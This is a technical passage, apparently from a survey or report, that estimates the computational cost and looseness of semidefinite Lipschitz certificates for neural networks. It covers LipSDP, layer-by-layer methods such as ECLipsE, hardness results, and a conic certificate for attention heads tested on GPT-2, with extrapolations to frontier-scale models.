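| Any of 10,000 tokens | 100 billion | 800 gigabytes | 80 billion terabytes | 8 × 10²² |

If only the latest token may vary, reading the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. The weights fill 8 terabytes in double precision, and the chips have to read them twice for each multiplication. Each H200 chip reads 4.8 terabytes per second, so the 57 needed to hold the weights could finish two million multiplications in about a day and a half.

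At top speed, one H200 would take about 75 years to do the arithmetic for the 10,000-token document, and 10,000 H200s would take just under three days. Lanczos also has to store its earlier vectors, and 200 of them take up 160 terabytes, the memory of about 1,100 H200s. A large AI company has enough chips for both the arithmetic and the storage.

The model needs about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations to read the document and produce the next token. Certifying one property of its response would take four million times as much computation. Certifying one property for each of about 1,250 prompts would take as much computation as the whole training run. Unless a bound for all inputs is available, certificates that take this much computation make sense only for a few unusually important prompts.

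The estimate also rests on two assumptions that nobody has tested at scale. It assumes that every component has a usable quadratic constraint, which is doubtful for attention, and that the number of multiplications found for networks with at most a few tens of thousands of neurons carries over to frontier models. Under the worst-case rule for first-order methods, if two million multiplications bring the bound within 10% of the optimum, getting within 1% could take 200 million, and the total would rise to about 8% of the training run. Starting from the norm-product multipliers helps, but the 18% improvement on AlexNet's larger part suggests that the solver may not get far from its starting point on big problems. Alternatively, LipSDP itself may be unable to improve the bound much further on those layers. Nobody can distinguish between these explanations without an exact solution for comparison.

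### When the record might reach ten million neurons

The single SDP of Fazlyab and colleagues handled 5,000 neurons in 2019, and SDP-CROWN handled 65,000 in 2025. This 13-fold increase over six years amounts to growth of about 53% a year. If that rate continued, the record would reach ten million neurons around 2037, and the 100 billion neurons of a 10,000-token document around 2058.

With only two points, the date depends almost entirely on which two one picks. The same calculation gives very different answers for other records that have an equal claim to be on the list:

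| First record | Later record | Ten million neurons reached |
|---|---|---|
| Single SDP, 5,000 neurons, 2019 | Feedback loop with 5,000 thin layers, 250,000 neurons, 2026 | 2033 |
| Single SDP, 5,000 neurons, 2019 | SDP-CROWN, 65,000 neurons, 2025 | 2037 |
| Dathathri and colleagues, 20,000 neurons, 2020 | SDP-CROWN, 65,000 neurons, 2025 | 2046 |
| LipSDP, 50,000 neurons, 2019 | SDP-CROWN, 65,000 neurons, 2025 | 2140 |

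The records also measure different things, since SDP-CROWN doesn't solve an SDP and the feedback loop was synthetic. Most of the growth since 2019 has come from researchers avoiding the full SDP by using fewer multipliers or smaller blocks, and faster hardware doesn't make the timing of such ideas predictable.

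## Whether layer-by-layer certificates stay tight

Splitting the linear matrix inequality (LMI) into layer-sized pieces lets researchers certify networks thousands of layers deep on a laptop. The certificates loosen because the methods fix each layer's multipliers before considering the rest of the network, not because of the split itself. On random networks, this looseness compounds by about 6% per layer with the more careful method and 15% with the faster one. Width is a bigger obstacle to computation than depth, because most of the tested layers have about a hundred neurons, while a frontier model's layers have tens of thousands.

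### Why only neighbouring layers interact

For a network with two hidden layers, the LipSDP inequality is

```
[   ρI       −W₁ᵀΛ₁          0        ]
[                                     ]
[ −Λ₁W₁       2Λ₁         −W₂ᵀΛ₂      ]  ⪰  0
[                                     ]
[   0        −Λ₂W₂     2Λ₂ − W₃ᵀW₃    ]
```

Two corner blocks of the matrix are zero because no term multiplies a change in the network's input by a change in the second hidden layer. The constraint on a ReLU, Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0, involves only the changes in the neuron's output (Δz) and input (Δv), and the input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. With 100 hidden layers, only about 3% of the blocks are nonzero.

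This pattern makes it possible to prove the inequality in pieces. Suppose each hidden layer has one ReLU and every weight is 1. With ρ and both multipliers set to 1, the matrix is

```
[  1  −1   0 ]
[ −1   2  −1 ]
[  0  −1   1 ]
```

and its quadratic form is (Δx − Δz₁)² + (Δz₁ − Δz₂)². The first square involves only the input and the first hidden layer, and the second involves only the two hidden layers.

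Chordal decomposition does the same for larger networks. It relies on a theorem about matrices whose zeros follow a pattern called chordal. The theorem implies that a LipSDP matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that each cover one pair of neighbouring layers. Splitting one large LMI into many small ones therefore leaves the best bound unchanged.

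The small LMIs still have to be solved together, because neighbouring pieces share a layer. In the example, the 2 in the middle has to be split into 1 and 1, because either piece would fail with less than 1. In a layer of n neurons, the shared part is an n-by-n matrix, so each layer adds about n²/2 unknowns. That is about 5,000 unknowns for 100 neurons and 1.5 billion for 55,000.

Wang and colleagues tested a chordal method by Anton Xue, Lars Lindemann and Rajeev Alur on feedback loops containing networks with 50 neurons per layer. The method gave the same bounds as the full SDP at 20, 40 and 60 layers, and both ran out of memory at 80.

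### Choosing multipliers one layer at a time

ECLipsE, a family of algorithms by Xu and Sivaranjani, avoids the joint problem. It chooses the multipliers for one layer, moves on to the next and never revises them. The only thing it passes forward is the matrix Sᵢ from the earlier layer-by-layer recursion, now with S₀ = I instead of ρI. This divides the whole inequality by ρ, so the algorithm can compute the bound at the end without guessing it first. If Δzᵢ lists the changes in layer i's outputs, the constraints on the layers so far guarantee that

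|Δx|² ≥ ΔzᵢᵀSᵢΔzᵢ.

In the more careful version, the algorithm chooses Λᵢ by solving a small SDP that finds the largest c for which Sᵢ − cWᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ is positive semidefinite. This condition and the inequality above imply that the numbers arriving at the next layer change by at most 1/√c times the change in the network's input. At the output layer, 1/√c is the Lipschitz bound for the whole network. Although Sᵢ contains products of multipliers, a standard rewriting turns the condition into an LMI with about twice as many rows as the layer has neurons.

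ECLipsE-Fast replaces the SDP with a formula. It gives every neuron in a layer the multiplier 1/L², where L is the bound proved so far on the numbers arriving at that layer.

The small SDP can lose tightness because it includes only the next weight matrix, and multipliers chosen for that matrix may not suit the output. The formula leaves out even that matrix and gives all the neurons in a layer the same multiplier.

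A small network shows both losses. Take relu(x) + relu(−x) and insert a second hidden layer that applies a ReLU to each of the two numbers again. They are already nonnegative, so nothing changes, and the true Lipschitz constant is still 1. The methods give these bounds:

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Norm product | 2 |
| Formula | 1.63 |
| One small SDP per layer | 1.41 |
| Full LipSDP | 1.30 |

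Solving the small SDP for the first layer gives multipliers of 1/2. These give a bound of 1.41 on the pair of numbers going into the second layer, the best that LipSDP's constraints allow. With those multipliers fixed, no choice at the second layer can bring the final bound below 1.41. Solving the full SDP gives first-layer multipliers of 2/3, which loosen the bound on the pair to 1.5 but give a bound of 1.30 for the whole network.

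The formula also starts with 1/2, but at the second layer it gives 1/2 again, where the small SDP gives 1. The formula allows for a large change in the difference between the two numbers, although the output depends only on their sum. The remaining gap between 1.30 and 1 comes from LipSDP itself.

### Random networks of 30 to 70 layers

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on 20 random networks with five inputs, two outputs, 30 to 70 layers, and 60 to 120 neurons per layer. They scaled every weight matrix to a gain between 0.8 and 2.5. For the networks with 60 neurons per layer, they could also solve the full problem using the formulation of Pauli and colleagues, which had given the same bounds as LipSDP to three decimal places on 20 smaller networks.

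The bounds for 60 neurons per layer were:

| Layers | Norm product | Formula | One SDP per layer | Ten-layer SDPs, multiplied | Full SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50,700 | 40.4 | 3.21 | 1.29 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 1.04 billion | 4,870 | 71.6 | 24.9 | 5.32 |
| 70 | 74 trillion | 2.76 million | 9,120 | 1,760 | 201 |

All the methods give much tighter bounds than the norm product, but the faster methods' bounds get looser relative to the full SDP's as depth grows. With one SDP per layer, the bound is 5.6 times the full SDP's at 30 layers and 45 times at 70 layers. The formula's bound is 70 times the full SDP's at 30 layers and almost 14,000 times at 70 layers.

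These ratios correspond to a nearly constant loss per layer, 5 to 6% for the small SDPs and about 15% for the formula at all five depths tested. If the same rates held over the 92 expert layers of Kimi K3, the bound from the small SDPs would be roughly 150 times that of the full SDP, and the bound from the formula roughly 400,000 times. This is only a rough guide, because the tested networks were random and narrow, and had no attention.

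The fifth column of the table comes from a simpler approach, which cuts the network into blocks of ten layers, runs LipSDP on each block and multiplies the results. Multiplying ignores how the blocks fit together, as the norm product does for single layers, but the bounds were still 1.6 to 5.2 times tighter than those from one SDP per layer on all 20 networks. Choosing ten layers' multipliers jointly tightened the bounds more than passing a matrix through the whole network did. An algorithm that did both might do better.

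The formula was the fastest method. For 70 layers of 120 neurons, it took about half a second on a laptop, while the small SDPs took 13 minutes and the ten-layer SDPs took 27 minutes with three running in parallel. Width slowed the full SDP more than depth did. With 60 neurons per layer, it took about two minutes at 30 layers and nine minutes at 70, but with 80 neurons per layer it took more than an hour at every depth.

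Width had less effect on the gap between the two fast methods. At 60 layers, the formula's bound was 154 times the small SDPs' bound with 60 neurons per layer and 176 times with 120. We don't know whether both methods' bounds move further from the full SDP's as layers widen, because the full SDP soon becomes too slow to compare against.

### Bounds for small input regions

Xu and Sivaranjani also extended their method to local bounds, which hold in a ball around a chosen input. At each layer, the matrix from the previous layer also gives a separate bound on how fast each neuron's input can change. If a neuron's input is 3 at the centre of the ball, its bound is 20 and the radius is 0.1, then the neuron's input changes by at most 2 and stays between 1 and 5 throughout the ball.

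Suppose that neuron is a leaky ReLU with slope 1 for positive inputs and 0.01 for negative ones. Over this ball its slope is exactly 1. A narrower range of slopes gives a tighter matrix for the next layer, which narrows the ranges there too.

The test used a random network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLUs and a norm-product bound of 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The network's gradient norm at the centre of the ball was 0.0015, so no valid bound can be lower than that. The table includes a middle option, an SDP with one multiplier shared by the whole layer.

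| Radius | SDP, one multiplier per neuron | SDP, one multiplier per layer | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 938,000 | 1.85 million | 18.1 million |
| 0.2 | 84,700 | 660,000 | 12.0 million |
| 0.04 | 0.0090 | 67,500 | 6.0 million |
| 0.008 | 0.0021 | 0.0069 | 2.7 million |
| 0.00032 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 601,000 |

As the radius shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04, the tightest bound falls by a factor of more than nine million. Once the method can show that most neurons stay on one side of zero, each layer makes the next one easier to bound. In the smallest ball, the network is linear, and the certificate gives its gain exactly.

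The formula never reaches that point. It extends every range of slopes down to zero, which simplifies the calculation, so it treats a neuron whose slope is known to be 1 as if its slope could be anything from 0 to 1. At the smallest radius, its bound is still about 390 million times the gradient norm.

The bounds varied just as abruptly across the 20 random networks. For a ball of radius 1, the tightest version gave a bound below 0.01 on 12 networks and between 55 and 37,000 on the other eight. A local certificate can thus be nearly exact for one deep network and useless for another of the same size.

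The gain was smaller on a trained network. Xu and Sivaranjani trained a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, penalizing large gradients. Their local bounds, with one multiplier per layer, guaranteed an average radius 6.1 times as large as the norm-product bound did. Looseness accumulates across layers, so a network this shallow has much less of it to remove than one with 30 layers.

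### A feedback loop with a network and unmodelled dynamics

The feedback loops that Wang and colleagues certified have three parts: a machine described by known equations, a neural network, and a component that nobody has modelled exactly. In their first test, the machine has a single state x, which changes at each step according to

next x = −0.5x + (sum of the network's 50 outputs) + 0.5q + 0.4d.

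The network reads x, and d is an outside disturbance. The unmodelled component receives p = 2.5x + 0.6d and returns q. Two integral quadratic constraints describe this component. The first limits the difference in q between two runs of the loop to at most about 0.36 times the difference in p. The second includes a filter, so it limits fast and slow changes differently.

The aim is to bound the incremental gain from d to a performance signal, e = 2x + 0.9d. The proof uses an energy-like quantity V, a quadratic function of the difference between the two runs' states. At each step, allowing for the constraints, the LMI ensures that V rises by no more than

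γ|Δd|² − |Δe|².

Since V can't be negative, adding up all the steps shows that the total of |Δe|² is at most γ times the total of |Δd|², plus the initial value of V. The incremental gain is therefore at most √γ.

Closing the loop connects the network's last layer back to the machine. This puts nonzero blocks in the corners of the matrix, so the recursion for a plain chain no longer covers the whole problem. To get round this, Wang and colleagues alternate between the network and the rest of the loop:

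1. They choose multipliers for every layer except the last, using ECLipsE, one of its variants or the first-order solver LipDiff.
2. They hold those multipliers fixed and solve a small SDP for the last layer and the machine.
3. They hold all the network's multipliers fixed and adjust the matrix that measures the size of changes at the network's input. The next round starts from this matrix.

The procedure stops when it finds a certificate or after ten rounds without one. A failure doesn't show that the loop is unsafe, or even that the full SDP would fail.

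They compared their method with the full SDP and with small-gain tests. They also tested a machine with five states and the spacecraft docking example, in which each thruster's force may differ from the command by up to 5%. The best bounds on the incremental gain were:

| Loop | Layers in the network | Full SDP | Scalable method | Small-gain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 40 | 6.47 | 6.52 | 7.44 |
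| One state | 100 | Out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| One state | 5,000 | Out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five states | 40 | 7.80 | 8.01 | 10.26 |
| Five states | 5,000 | Out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

In these rows, the scalable method comes within a few per cent of the full SDP wherever the two can be compared. Most of its best results used LipDiff in the first step. At 5,000 layers, LipDiff ran out of memory and ECLipsE's small SDPs took more than an hour, so the bounds there come from newer formulas by Syed and Hu. At 100 layers in the one-state loop, the different formulas gave bounds from 7.88 to 10.32, compared with 6.49 for LipDiff.

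The result at 5,000 layers is weaker evidence about tightness than it looks. If the network's gain is g, the sum of its 50 outputs can be as large as √50·g, or about 7g, times x. Even without the unmodelled component, the small-gain test can succeed only if 7g is below 0.5, so the proved gain must be below about 0.07. The test networks therefore shrink any change so strongly that even a loose bound could pass the test. The result shows that the method's memory use and running time are manageable at extreme depth, but a network that has to preserve or amplify differences would be a harder test of tightness.

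The small-gain figures may also be higher than necessary. A small-gain test usually lets the solver choose the multiplier on the network's gain limit, but Wang and colleagues fix it at 1. Their test must therefore bound the size of x, q and d along with e, even if the network does nothing. Letting the solver choose the multiplier would probably narrow the gap, including the one between 1.79 and 1.15 in the docking example.

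### A certified loop may never settle

The certificate guarantees that, without disturbances, any two runs of the loop approach each other. It does not guarantee that either run approaches a fixed point, as Wang and colleagues prove with a counterexample. Suppose the network always outputs 1 and the state follows

next x = 0.5x + βx + 1,

where β alternates between 0.2 and 0.1. At each step, the difference between two runs shrinks to 0.7 or 0.6 of its previous size, and the LMI has a solution. Yet every run ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93 forever.

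This gap matters for a spacecraft that has to hold its position. Engineers can close it by showing that at least one run converges, for example by finding a state at which the loop stays at rest, because every other run must then converge to the same point. To prove only that the state stays bounded, Wang and colleagues need a stricter constraint on the unmodelled component, one that gives later moments more weight.

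### The cost of layers with 55,000 neurons

None of these networks has layers wider than 128 neurons, except the docking network, whose layers have up to 256. An expert layer in Kimi K3 has about 55,000 active neurons per token. The estimates below assume that only the latest token can vary and treat the model as a plain chain of 92 such layers, without attention.

Evaluating the formula mainly involves factorizing and multiplying matrices with 55,000 rows. That takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications per layer, or 20 seconds on one H200 chip at full speed. All 92 layers would take about half an hour. Each matrix takes up 24 gigabytes in double precision, so a few fit in the chip's memory.

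At this width, even the small SDPs each have about 55,000 unknowns and an LMI with 110,000 rows, and a single matrix of that size takes up 98 gigabytes. A solver written for the purpose might need 50 steps, each taking about as much compute as ten runs of the formula on the same layer. At one H200's speed, that would take about three hours per layer and ten days for the whole chain, and the memory would require several chips.

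Existing software is far from that. Xu and Sivaranjani's laptop took about 11 seconds for each layer of 120 neurons. If the time grew with the cube of the width, a layer of 55,000 neurons would take about 34 years.

| Method | Computation for 92 layers | Looseness relative to the full SDP, if the random-network rates held |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Half an hour on one H200 | About 400,000 times |
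| One SDP per layer | About 10 H200-days | About 150 times |

Solving ten layers at a time would probably tighten the bound further, as it did on the random networks, but it would take about 100 times as much computation, or roughly 1,000 H200-days. A large AI company could afford that for a single certificate.

A bound over all inputs would have to cover every expert, so each layer would be about 2.8 million neurons wide. At that width, even the formula would take about a month per layer on one H200, and one matrix would fill 61 terabytes.

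## Whether the bounds are inherently loose on ordinary networks and attention

With unlimited computing power, no bound on a ReLU network would have to be loose. Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input, and the network is linear once that pattern is fixed, so a computer could find the exact worst case by checking every pattern. But ten million neurons have up to 2^10,000,000 patterns, far too many to check. Without splitting the problem into cases, LipSDP's bound can be too high by any factor even when the solver finds the best multipliers, although certificates that use more facts about the ReLU can remove some of the error. Attention by itself has no global Lipschitz bound, but for very small changes to its inputs, a certificate for one attention head can come close to the true worst case.

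### Two neurons that LipSDP cannot bound tightly

LipSDP gave the exact Lipschitz constant, 1, for the network relu(x) + relu(−x). The network relu(x) − relu(−x), which computes x, also has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a norm-product bound of 2, but LipSDP can't improve on that bound.

If both multipliers equal some λ above 1, the smallest ρ that works is λ²/(λ − 1). This is lowest at λ = 2, where ρ = 4 and the matrix becomes

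```
[  4  −2   2 ]
[ −2   3   1 ]
[  2   1   3 ]
```

Its quadratic form is (2Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)² + 2(Δz₁ + Δz₂)², which is never negative, so the bound of √4 = 2 is valid.

No other multipliers do better. Between any two inputs, the first neuron has slope s₁ and the second has slope s₂, so the output changes by (s₁ + s₂)Δx. In the real network, s₁ + s₂ always equals 1. When x goes from −1 to 2, for example, the slopes are 2/3 and 1/3. LipSDP's constraints only keep each slope between 0 and 1, so they allow both to be 1, which would make the output change twice as much as the input.

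LipSDP can't rule this out because its matrix contains the weights but not the biases. The network relu(x + 1) − relu(−x + 1) has the same weights, and therefore the same matrix. Both of its neurons are on when x is between −1 and 1, so its slope there is 2. Any method that ignores the biases must give both networks the same bound, which must be at least 2.

Kuang and colleagues construct networks in which this loss grows with the width of the layer. With 100 neurons, for example, each receives x plus a bias, and the output alternately subtracts and adds their results. If every bias is 1, the neurons cancel and the output is always zero. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the subtracted neurons turn on at x = −1 and the others only at x = 1, so between those points the output falls with slope 50. LipSDP gives a bound of 50 in both cases, which is exact for the second network and infinitely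 loose for the first. Kuang and colleagues conclude that ignoring biases can loosen the bound by a factor proportional to the width at each layer, and so by a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

### Adding facts about several neurons at once

Fazlyab and colleagues originally included constraints on pairs of neurons in LipSDP, to use the fact that every neuron applies the same function. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) note in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* that the lemma behind those constraints is wrong. The lemma implies that if one neuron's input rises more than another's, its output can't rise less. But if one ReLU neuron's input rises from 1 to 2 and another's rises from −3 to −1, the second input rises more and only the first neuron's output changes. LipSDP therefore now has just one multiplier per neuron.

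*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives every valid quadratic constraint on the changes in a layer of ReLUs. Even that complete set can't bring the bound for relu(x) − relu(−x) below 2. If the inputs to two ReLUs go from (1, 2) to (2, 1), both slopes are 1, and the layer itself allows this. It can't happen in this function because the two inputs are always x and −x, but the constraints can't use that fact because they cover only how the inputs change, not their values.

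Constraints on the values do give the exact answer. A ReLU with input v and output z satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0. Let z₁ = relu(x), z₂ = relu(−x) and f = z₁ − z₂. Expanding the brackets and using the two equalities gives

(x − f)² + (z₁ − x)(z₂ + x) + z₁z₂ = 0.

The first term is a square, and each of the other two is a product of nonnegative numbers, so all three must be zero. Hence f = x, and the Lipschitz constant is 1. The factor-of-2 error therefore comes from LipSDP's choice of constraints, not from semidefinite certificates in general.

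Using the extra facts takes a lot of computation. The proof multiplies constraints from two different neurons, and ten million neurons form about 50 trillion pairs. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also give the complete set of constraints on values, which only the ReLU and its mirror image −relu(−v) satisfy in full. A constraint on n neurons belongs to the set if it meets 2ⁿ conditions, or about 10³⁰ for a layer of 100. In practice they use a simpler SDP with only some of these constraints, which they tested on small academic examples. Kuang and colleagues mention an October 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that reduces such losses by running the SDP inside an exponential-time algorithm.

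A better description of an activation function can sometimes make a loose bound exact. The activation function MaxMin sorts its inputs in pairs and never increases the distance between two inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. When MaxMin is written with the ReLUs relu(a − b) and relu(b − a), the standard constraints give a looser bound of √2. Pauli and colleagues recover the exact value by describing the sorting directly and adding the fact that sorting two numbers leaves their sum unchanged.

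### Limits on every efficient method

Some looseness does not depend on the choice of relaxation. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can compute it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

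Approximate answers can be as hard to compute as exact ones. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) starts from a result by Froese and colleagues that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output. Exact verification involves this kind of question, such as whether a wrong class can ever score higher than the right one.

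If the original output is never positive, adding a ReLU to that network's output makes it always zero, so the new network's Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is above 0. A method that approximated the constant within any factor would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would solve the hard problem of deciding whether the original output is ever positive. Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is therefore NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

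Kuang and colleagues give a small network on which LipSDP's bound is loose. The first neuron computes y = relu(1,000x) and the second computes relu(−1,000y). Since y is never negative, the second neuron always outputs 0. The network's true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but LipSDP's bound is a million.

The difficulty arises even with one input. The function relu(2x) − 2relu(2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x reaches 1. Applying it 30 times in a row gives a network with one input, 60 neurons and over a billion straight pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses this folding to encode a logic problem in a deep network with one input. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always estimate the Lipschitz constant of such networks to within a factor of 22/21, or about 5%.

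Restricting the bound to a region of inputs doesn't remove the problem either. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), Jordan and Dimakis rule out good, efficient approximations of local constants for two distance measures other than Euclidean distance, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. The constant is easy to compute, however, if the region is so small that no ReLU switches on or off within it.

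These theorems apply to every efficient method, including ones not yet invented. But they only rule out methods that give tight bounds on every network, and a certificate only has to be tight for the network being certified. The proofs rely on networks whose weights encode a graph or a logic problem, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce such weights. Still, the theorems mean that nobody can guarantee a tight bound in advance, so researchers have to measure the looseness by comparing each bound with the best attack they can find.

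Results on trained networks have been mixed. The SDP of Dathathri and colleagues uses the exact constraints on each ReLU's values, including biases. It came fairly close to the limit set by attacks on a digit classifier but fell well short of it on photograph classifiers.

### Limits on particular relaxations

Many verifiers replace each ReLU with a convex region that contains its graph. If the neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, the smallest such region is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At input 0, the triangle allows any output from 0 to ½. If a verifier applies it separately to the two neurons in relu(x) − relu(−x), the relaxed network can output anything from −½ to ½ at x = 0, where the true output is 0. The triangle is already the smallest convex region for a single ReLU, so the error comes from handling the neurons one at a time.

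Even the best convex relaxation of each individual neuron can be too loose to prove a property of the whole network, according to *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023). Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. A verifier can get past it by relaxing several neurons together, or by using an SDP that includes products between them. For example, the identity relu(x) − relu(−x) = x constrains two neurons together and gives exactly 0 at x = 0.

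Some SDPs are exact for a single hidden layer. This happens when the solution matrix X has rank 1, because X then describes one real input instead of a blend of several. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions under which the 2019 safety-verification method of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas has such a solution. The conditions cover a single neuron, and one layer whose inputs fill an ellipsoid. They also cover one layer whose inputs fill a box if the weight matrix is diagonal, meaning that each neuron receives only one input, which it shares with no other neuron. Trained layers mix their inputs, so the box result covers few of them.

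Lan and colleagues cite a proof by Richard Zhang that an SDP relaxation can be exact for one hidden layer but becomes loose for several. They also report that the tightest SDP method available to them was still considerably loose on large networks. This looseness remains even if a solver handles all the layers together, so it is separate from the loss that comes from choosing multipliers one layer at a time.

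Lan and colleagues tighten the SDP with extra constraints, then split the problem into cases and solve a new SDP for each. In principle, the bounds converge to the exact answer. The hardness theorems imply that the number of cases must grow extremely large on some networks, but they don't establish whether that happens on any useful network.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz bound

All of these results concern networks that multiply their inputs only by fixed weights. Attention also multiplies inputs by each other. An attention head turns each token into three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. To process a token, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of each token it has access to, which gives each of those tokens a score. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of these exponentials to get weights that add up to 1. The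 head outputs the average of the tokens' values, using these weights.

Suppose each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. The current token is q, and the two earlier tokens are R and −R. The scores are then q², qR and −qR. At q = 0 all three weights are 1/3 and the output is 0. The slope of the output with respect to q at that point is

(1 + 2R²)/3,

because R enters twice, first in the score and again in the value. With R = 10 the slope is 67, and moving q from 0 to 0.1 raises the output to about 5.8. A larger R gives a steeper slope, without limit, so no Lipschitz bound holds for all inputs. LipSDP needs a fixed range of slopes for each nonlinear part, so it can't cover this operation unless someone restricts the inputs or changes the architecture.

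Many transformers restrict a head's inputs to some extent with layer normalization, which subtracts a token's average from its entries and divides them by their typical size before the token reaches the head. This keeps R from growing without limit, so such a model can have a finite global bound, but the bound would be useless.

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, illustrates this. Its tokens have 768 entries, so a normalized token has a length of about 28 before learned scaling. Setting R = 28 in the example gives a slope of about 520. Layer normalization also has a steep slope, because it divides a token whose entries are nearly equal by a tiny number. With GPT-2's settings, that can amplify a change about 316 times. Multiplying these two factors over the model's 12 blocks gives a bound of around 10⁶², though this is a rough illustration that ignores the learned weights.

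### Which part of attention makes certification hard

A local certificate avoids this by letting the tokens vary only within small sets. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, analyses one head with fixed weights. The goal is to find the largest value of a linear function of the head's output, such as the head's direct contribution to one next word's lead over another.

Ataei proves that the problem is NP-hard with only two tokens, if both vary in boxes and one supplies the query. The proof uses MaxCut, the problem of finding the best split of a graph's points into two groups. A corner of a box puts each coordinate at its upper or lower limit, just as a split puts each point in one of the two groups. Ataei chooses the weights so that the largest possible score determines how good the best split is. The values stay fixed, so the difficulty comes entirely from multiplying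 a varying query by a varying key.

Approximation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always approximate the answer to within 1/200 of the output's range when the score between the two tokens can move by between 1.12 and 2. Like the hardness results for ReLU networks, this result limits every efficient method on the worst instances.

The softmax doesn't cause the difficulty. If the values were fixed and the scores could vary freely within given intervals, we could find the worst case by sorting the tokens by value, because the worst case raises the scores of the tokens with the highest values and lowers the rest.

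The problem is also easy when the query is fixed. The head's output exceeds a number c exactly when the sum of

exp(score) × (value − c)

over all tokens is positive. With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so a computer can maximize the terms separately. It then searches for the c at which the total is zero, and that c is the exact worst case. On GPT-2 this took a median of 0.13 seconds per head.

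The same method handles lists of substitutes for each token, even when the query varies. With 20 tokens and ten candidates for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations but only ten fixed-query problems to solve, one for each candidate query. This partly answers the objection of Agarwal and colleagues that people change prompts by swapping whole tokens. But a list of words gives a simple list of vectors only in the first block of the model. In later blocks, each vector also depends on the words before it.

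### A relaxation that tightens quickly for small changes

When the query varies over a convex set such as a ball, Ataei uses a relaxation that accounts for how the scores and values vary together. It puts the changes in the tokens and the attention weights into one vector, and replaces every product of two entries with an unknown in a positive semidefinite matrix. The scores and the head's output are then linear in the unknowns.

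The exponential in the softmax needs further constraints. An attention weight a equals exp(t), where t is its logarithm. The requirement a ≥ exp(t) is convex, so the program can include it exactly. But a ≤ exp(t) isn't convex, so the relaxation replaces the curve with the straight line between its end points. If t can vary over an interval of width w, the line lies above the curve by at most w²/8 times the largest possible value of a. For a weight of at most 1, that bound is about 0.001 when w = 0.1 and 0.125 when w = 1.

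Because w shrinks in proportion to the perturbation's size, this error shrinks with the square of that size. Ataei proves that the error of the whole relaxation does too, so halving the perturbation radius cuts the error to about a quarter. The output's range only halves, so the bound becomes nearly exact for small enough perturbations. The constants in the proof don't depend explicitly on the number of tokens or their dimension. Ataei also gives an example in which this relaxation's error shrinks only quadratically, so a better analysis couldn't prove a faster rate.

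### What the certificate achieved on GPT-2

Ataei tested the certificate on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Every token the head read could move within a ball around its normalized vector. For heads that read five tokens, the table shows the median overestimate as a share of the output's possible range. CROWN is a standard form of linear bound propagation, and α-CROWN also optimizes the slopes of the linear bounds.

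| Radius, relative to the token's length | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The certificate was tighter than bound propagation in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. In half of them, the query was fixed and Ataei could compute the exact worst case, so the certificate's measured accuracy doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. CROWN's overestimate in that half was 4.4 to 4.7 times as large as the certificate's.

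The accurate range is narrow because GPT-2's scores change sharply when the input changes slightly. According to Ataei, the quadratic regime ends when tokens move by about 0.4% of their length. At a radius of 1%, only 37% of the certificates came within 10% of the output's range, across heads that read 5, 9 or 13 tokens. Replacing a word probably changes its vector by much more than 1%, so a ball of that radius is unlikely to contain another word's vector.

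Splitting the range of a score into cases can recover some accuracy. On one prompt, with 24 SDPs per head, it cut the median gap at a radius of 1% from 8.7% to 2.0%. The hardness theorem covers boxes, and these tests used balls, so it doesn't rule out this improvement. For balls with several keys, nobody has settled how hard the problem is.

Bound propagation is much faster than solving the certificate's SDP. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case, while the SDP took a median of 22 seconds with a varying query and five tokens. With nine tokens it took 115 seconds, and with 13 it took 382 seconds and used up to 18 gigabytes of memory. Ataei ran these tests on a workstation without graphics processors.

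### From one head to a whole model

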